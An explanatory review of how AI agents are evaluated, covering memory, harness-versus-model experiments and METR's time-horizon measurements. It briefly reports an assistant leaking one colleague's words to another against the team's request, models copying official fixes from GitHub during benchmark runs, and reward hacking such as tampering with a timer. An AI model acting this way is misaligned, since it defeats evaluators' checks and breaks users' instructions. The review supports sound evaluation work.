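Evidence on how memory affects agents over weeks or months is mostly anecdotal. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving state than on controlling, repairing or deleting it. They use the collection to map the field and do not treat it as complete.

The individual cases do support parts of their argument. In Martin's Pokémon runs, a false note kept causing the same mistake until a separate process corrected it. Audel's memory has no limits on scope. All its conversations go into the same stream, so it often tells one colleague what another has said, even though the Laude team has asked it not to. The team now assumes that anything told to Audel will reach everyone. Separate memories for each person would prevent many of these leaks but would weaken Audel's ability to connect different people's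 work, which is one of the things the team likes about it.

Researchers could give two copies of an assistant the same events for several months and clear one copy's memory every night. Comparing the copies' results week by week would show when the accumulated notes began to help or harm. They would need to repeat this with several different sequences of events, because one bad early note could affect everything after it.

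Ding and colleagues offer a more limited test, a protocol called AOEP-v0. It gives an agent a series of events, takes snapshots of its stored state, and scores both the quality of its answers and whether it changed or repaired that state correctly. In a pilot, they found that current memory software does not expose some of the information this scoring needs. The protocol can therefore identify gaps in the software's records, but measuring how often deployed assistants act on bad memories would still require longer trials.

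## Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately

The SWE-agent paper tested its full interface with two models, and Rajasekaran changed his model and his harness at about the same time. To separate the effects of model and harness, researchers use a crossed design, in which they run several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks.

Suppose model A scores 50 with a simple harness and 60 with a better one. If model B scores 40 and 50, the better harness adds 10 points to both models, and A leads with both harnesses. If B instead scores 40 and 70, the better harness helps B more, and which model leads depends on the harness. This dependence is called an interaction.

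*MedicalHarness* (2026), a benchmark of medical tasks, splits the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$ into an overall average and four deviations from it:

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $\alpha_m$ is the difference between the model's average and $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the same difference for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the difference between the pair's average and the sum of those three terms, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the difference between one run's score and the pair's average. If $\alpha_m$ accounts for most of the variation, scores mostly reflect the model. A large $\beta_h$ shifts the scores of all models that share a harness by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking, but a large $\gamma_{mh}$ can.

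### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similar in ability. They say their claim would be refuted if a crossed experiment on such tasks showed that scores vary more between models than between harnesses.

One such experiment, run in spring 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted every problem twice in each of three harnesses, with at most 50 steps per attempt. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised older steps, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full harness added a check after every step, a detector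 for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over the two runs. GLM-5.1's average is 58.17, so its three scores lie 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above it. The variance is the mean of the squared distances:

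$$\frac{5.67^2 + 1.67^2 + 7.33^2}{3} \approx 29.6.$$

The three harness variances average 18.48 and the three model variances average 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. *MedicalHarness* points out that both averages include the interaction between harness and model. With the interaction separated out, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in this table, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also counted how often changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-5.4, for example, beats GLM-5.1 in the minimal harness but loses to it in the full one. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine such comparisons, and the order reversed in six.

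Across the three models, the full harness cost about 10% more than the minimal one and used about 25% fewer tokens, so a much larger budget does not explain the gains, as it could in Rajasekaran's comparison. In the transcripts, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke a previously passing test. The full harness caught many failed edits and ineffective test commands before the agent submitted its work.

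### How far the 7.8 ratio holds

The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose to compare, and they do not claim that it is universal. They selected these three models because they had almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which made a small model variance likely. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 15 points lower in every harness, the harness variances would be the same, but the ratio would fall to 0.3. The minimal harness was also deliberately bare, and the ratio is 3.3 without it.

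Chance matters too. Each score comes from 200 attempts, and if these were independent, a score near 58% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

With that much noise, three equally good models would show an average variance of about 8, which is more than the 2.37 in the experiment. The true model variance could therefore be zero, which makes any ratio that divides by it unstable.

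The attempts are not really independent, because every combination faced the same 100 problems. Differences in difficulty largely cancel when comparing two scores, so 3.5 points probably overstates the uncertainty. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one problem, but such close agreement is unusual. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified spread over 2.2 to 6 points.

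The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. Six is the maximum for three models and three harnesses, because at most two of the three pairs of harnesses can disagree about the order of any two models. If each harness ranked the three models at random, all six reversals would appear 47% of the time. Three of the six also depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved problem in 200 attempts.

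The main harness effect still holds. Every model improved from the minimal to the improved harness and again from the improved to the full one, and the average score rose from 53.2% to 63.2%. That 10-point gain is about 3.5 standard errors, even if the attempts are treated as independent. Harness design can therefore matter more than the choice between closely matched models. The experiment does not show how much more it matters in general, or establish that the ranking of these three models changes.

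### Gaps on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards show larger gaps. Gorinova and colleagues list nine results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the spread among the six leading models in the standard harness, which were all within 4.9 points of each other. Claude Code had the lowest of the nine scores on Terminal-Bench but beat the standard harness on SWE-bench Pro, though the two comparisons used slightly different models.

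Different teams built these harnesses, with different budgets and amounts of tuning for the benchmark. Some harnesses may also have been poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reduced these problems by running the tests themselves. They collected 21,730 runs from nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

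On a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent beat a general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons. A specialised harness for reproducing scientific papers won 9 of 12. Some gaps were very large. GPT-5 solved 46% of the coding problems in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness, according to leaderboard figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite.

On the leaderboard, the better harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models in one called SeeAct. Testing Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, while testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

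Harnesses still have faults when testing is centralised. On three of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

### Four harnesses on six benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues, whose notation for the agent loop appears in the first section, published a larger crossed study in October 2026. They tested four existing harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks and repeated every task four times. Including some additional configurations, they analysed 52,168 runs. The table gives average scores on the 45 problems in SWE-bench Verified that should take an experienced developer at least an hour.

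| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek beats Kimi by 26 points in Codex CLI but loses to it by 17 in OpenCode. Variation between reruns is unlikely to explain gaps this large, so this is much better evidence of a reversal than the half-point leads in the smaller experiment.

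All four models ran on four of the benchmarks. Splitting the variance of the published average scores gives very different results for each.

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction | Ratio of harness to model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench (planning with long contexts) | 9% | 67% | 23% | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, 45 long problems | 34% | 34% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 58% | 13% | 29% | 0.5 |
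| VitaBench (customer services) | 86% | 3% | 11% | 0.1 |

The last column shows the ratio that was 7.8 in the smaller experiment. The percentages include some chance variation, and four models and four harnesses are small samples. But every row uses the same models and harnesses, so the differences between rows come from the tasks and the test conditions.

Some of these differences make sense. On VitaBench, the researchers disabled the harnesses' own tools and let agents act only through the benchmark's functions, which left less for the harness to affect. LOCA-Bench tests context management much more heavily. All four models did best on it in Codex CLI, where MiniMax scored 87%, compared with no more than 24% in any other harness.

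### Clean runs and useful results

Zhang and colleagues measure operational validity, which they score separately from task performance, with a valid completion rate. This is the share of runs that end normally and leave something to assess, whether or not the work is correct. Let $U_i$ be 1 if run $i$ meets both conditions and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be its task score. Over $n$ runs,

$$\text{VCR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i, \qquad J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i S_i.$$

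The joint score $J$ counts only points earned in valid runs. A harness's fit for a model is its $J$ as a percentage of the best $J$ any tested harness achieved with that model on the same benchmark. If the best harness earns 60 and another earns 48, the second has a fit of 80. Zhang and colleagues average fit over the benchmarks, then combine the results for different models with a geometric mean, which penalises a harness that suits one model very badly.

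OpenCode had the highest combined fit, at 87, and DeepAgents had the lowest, at 64. OpenCode stayed first whichever single model or benchmark the researchers left out, although the order below it changed. Codex CLI had a fit of 91 for Qwen3.6 but only 60 for Kimi K2.7, so the best harness across several models was not the best for every model.

Interaction residuals measure how well a pair works beyond what the averages predict. If $v_{mh}$ is the valid completion rate of model $m$ in harness $h$, then

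$$\Delta_{mh} = v_{mh} - \bar{v}_m - \bar{v}_h + \bar{v},$$

where the bars stand for the model's average, the harness's average and the overall average. Kimi in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below the prediction on the long coding problems and 14.4 above it on LOCA-Bench. Its average over the six benchmarks was almost exactly zero, which hides both effects.

Kimi's results on ClawMark, the benchmark of simulated office days, show how little a valid run can mean.

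| Harness | Valid completion rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 |

Kimi scored 70 in OpenCode, so the model can do much of this work. Codex CLI can also support the tasks, since MiniMax and Qwen scored 58 and 61 in it. The failure therefore comes from the combination of Kimi and Codex CLI, and an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed it.

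Zhang and colleagues looked in Kimi's replies for the cause of the 58-point gap. Some replies included reasoning about what the model would do next, but no tool request or visible text. These empty replies occurred in 40.5% of runs in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI and none that they could identify in the other two harnesses. But within Pi CLI and Codex CLI, runs with empty replies scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so empty replies cannot explain most of the gap. The main cause could still be a compatibility fault that a small change would fix.

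### How well harnesses agree on model rankings

Even a large harness effect is harmless to a ranking of models if it raises every score equally. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how similar two rankings would be if evaluators tested the same models on the same tasks in two different harnesses. They mainly used 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. With many tasks, their measure approaches

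$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from the interaction between model and harness. A value near 1 means that both harnesses would rank the models in nearly the same order.

The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are rough. The 95% intervals run from almost zero to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

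Hardy and colleagues also found that the reliability of a ranking of fixed model-harness pairs was between 0.94 and 0.99, but for the underlying models it was between 0.15 and 0.84. A leaderboard that reliably ranks the listed pairs can therefore be a poor guide for someone who will put the model in a different harness.

Adding tasks does little to fix this. With $k$ harnesses and unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

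$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/k}.$$

If the two variances are equal, reliability can reach at most 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.89 with eight. On the actual benchmarks, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised projected reliability more, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

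### Changing the harness or repeating the run

Liu and Han provide the strongest evidence against a large harness effect. They point out that most comparisons lack an obvious control, a repeat run of the same model in the same harness. Without it, nobody can tell whether a difference in results came from the new harness or from chance.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is a command line. They used the same 45 long problems as Zhang and colleagues, plus 445 others from SWE-bench Verified for some models. The agents had no internet access. Liu and Han discarded early runs with web access, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

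On the 45 long problems, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, from solved to unsolved or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. The harnesses' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

A sample of 45 problems would reveal a real 13-point difference only about half the time. With the larger set, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models, even though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every call.

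On the long problems, the variance between harnesses in Liu and Han's results is about 0.04 times the variance between models. But the model variance is large because their models scored from about 26% to 82%, just as it was small in the earlier experiment because the three models were similar. Leaving out the strongest and weakest models raises the ratio to about 0.35.

They also found exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, so 34 attempts ended at that point, and 33 of them failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the long problems, but its scores in the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other on the larger set.

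The harness often affected cost more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was only 8%.

Liu and Han's results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues' gaps of more than 30 points on the same 45 problems involved MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7, which scored lowest in DeepAgents and Codex CLI. Liu and Han tested neither those models nor those harnesses. Both studies tested Qwen3.6 in OpenCode, which scored 22% in one and 24% in the other. Both sets of results are consistent with a pattern in which most established harnesses perform similarly with most models, and a few combinations perform very badly.

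### METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found little benefit from switching to a commercial harness. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR usually runs models in its own two general harnesses, so critics had suggested that Claude Code and Codex would produce longer horizons.

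In February 2026, METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose and rate each action. To measure uncertainty, METR recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and earlier checks with other models had not found major improvements either.

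These results don't rule out a moderate effect. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A comparison on the same tasks should be more precise, but a harness that lengthened the horizon by, say, 30% could easily go undetected.

The test conditions may also have disadvantaged the commercial harnesses, which companies design mainly for people who check on the agent as it works. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thought small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. A larger token budget made little difference to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

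METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If those results are confirmed, a comparison of the two models would depend somewhat on which of METR's harnesses was used.

### Which models and harnesses a study includes

Results from broader comparisons also differ on which factor matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed scores from many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Liu and Han cite a similar result from Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model.

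*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for clarification when a task is unclear, found more variation between harnesses than between models. But one unusual harness, NullClaw, accounted for 98.9% of the harness variance in how often agents asked. A range or variance depends on which models and harnesses a study includes, so one very weak model or one unusual harness can determine the result.

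Stronger models may depend less on the harness, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). On another measure, the correlation was slightly positive (+0.16).

Models can also score similarly because the harness does the task for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable online service. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched each page of records, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

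The scoring was faulty too, because it checked the answer's format and not whether the records were right. Correcting the scoring alone left all the models tied, since the harness still made the important decisions. When the researchers also gave those decisions to the models, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. The models at zero may have struggled mainly with writing out the full list of records, which the new setup also required. Still, the original harness had made models with very different abilities look the same.

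## METR's time horizon and the effect of budget

A benchmark on which two models and a simple script all score about 97 can't distinguish better systems from worse ones. Most benchmarks eventually reach a point where they can't measure further progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so further progress would barely show. Researchers then move to a harder test, but its scores aren't on the same scale as the old ones.

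METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This puts very different models on one scale. By Lee's figures, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take three hours, 5,400 times longer.

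Task length is a natural measure for agents because their errors can compound. METR observed in its 2025 post of the same title that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

### From working times to a curve

METR begins with tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The suite it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours.

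METR pays skilled professionals to do these tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so successes after two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

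The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, though a technical note by METR gives eight as the typical number. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, in which the predicted success rate falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Because many tasks in the suite are closely related, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

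If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}.$$

The fit finds two numbers for each agent. The first, $h$, is the 50% horizon, because at $t = h$ the right-hand side is zero and $p$ is one half. The second, $b$, is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability $q$ gives

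$$t_q = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, which makes the same slope about 0.87.) The log-odds of 80% success are $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore $10 / 2^{2.31}$, or about 2 hours.

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
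|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon of three minutes at a 99% success rate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, the success rate on tasks of length $t$ would be $0.5^{t/h}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of $h$. Real curves can be much flatter. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for a model, so an agent fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones.

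### Human time and agent time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people. A 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 10 hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

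An agent can also run for a long time on a short task. The purchasing agent's order took 23 days, but a clerk might need only an hour of work to place and track it. That would make it a one-hour task on METR's scale.

METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a single 1,000-hour task, because a developer could give each problem to a separate copy of the model. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

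METR compares agents with professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project, like a freelancer or a new employee. A person who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks are also less messy than most paid work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

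### The configuration behind a horizon

METR's chart labels each horizon with a model's name, but every run tests the model in a complete configuration that includes a harness. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small set of development tasks to choose a harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. The published horizon is therefore an estimate of what the model can do in a harness that suits it reasonably well. METR's own comparison of harnesses found no significant gain from Claude Code or Codex.

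The software used to run the tests can also affect the measured horizon. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models in both systems on the older set of tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had a statistically significant difference in task scores, and on the newer tasks the two systems gave nearly the same horizons for the three models METR tested.

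Each run also has a limit on tokens and time. If the limit stops an agent that would have finished, the run counts as a failure, so METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

The last adjustment is for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a task's scoring program to report success without doing the task as intended. An agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. METR searches the transcripts with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and change scores where necessary. Without this step, an agent that was good at fooling the scorer would get a longer horizon. The reviewers' decisions matter most for long tasks, because the suite has few long tasks.

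### Measured growth up to early 2026

The first version of the chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growing about 3.3 times a year. The table shows some later estimates, all from the January 2026 suite. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
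| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. The figures in the first five rows predate it.

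The measured pace depends on the tasks as well as the models. The January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would give a slightly different trend.

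### Saturation above 16 hours

Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is wide because the suite had few tasks the model couldn't do. To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. If an agent solved everything, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, since every increase in $h$ would improve the fit. As models improve, their time horizons become more uncertain, whereas their scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together below the maximum.

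METR had doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but only to 31. It had timed people on just five of them, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours, the estimate before the March correction, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

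METR later found a case of this sensitivity in its own data. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation in general, so its results on these tasks may well be genuine, but those few tasks still had a large effect on its measured horizon.

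In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

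### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer, and work that is more open-ended.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, Cotra forecast that the horizon at the end of 2026 would most likely be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. A working week is at the upper end of that forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

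Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, which its researchers then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of these tests useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a test could pass METR's bar without its staff finding it useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

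The way models are trained may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the model's work, and a program can check whether code passes its tests much more easily than whether a research direction was well chosen. METR's automatically scored tasks resemble much of the models' training in this respect, so progress on them may overstate progress on other kinds of work.

METR has also broadened the evidence it uses to assess individual models. For its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including rating conceptual arguments and the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of an AI research competition. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic.

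### Errors in the curve and the human times

METR's estimate of a model's 50% time horizon can fall when the model's results improve. In a technical note on its method, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. This happened because METR fits a logistic curve to the results. A steep curve with a 12-hour horizon would predict almost no failures on very short tasks, so the real failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

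METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures, mostly because of better estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

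Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without using human completion times, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to relative ability even where its minutes and hours are wrong. But the flat stretch is a reason for caution about the longer tasks in the new suite, because doubling a task's length from 50 to 100 hours may not make it harder for an AI by the usual amount.

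The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the lengths of the longest listed tasks are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction suggests lowering those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

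*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, estimated how this uncertainty affects the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, because tasks that some experts fail are harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

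Such errors don't change the doubling time, because it depends on ratios. If every human time in the suite were double the true value, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. If METR had recruited better programmers for its hardest tasks, a task that takes a typical professional 40 hours might be recorded as 20 hours, and the chart would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

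Another objection is that the horizons don't describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their companies' models. For 1 September 2026, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That figure is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and not a METR measurement. It is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

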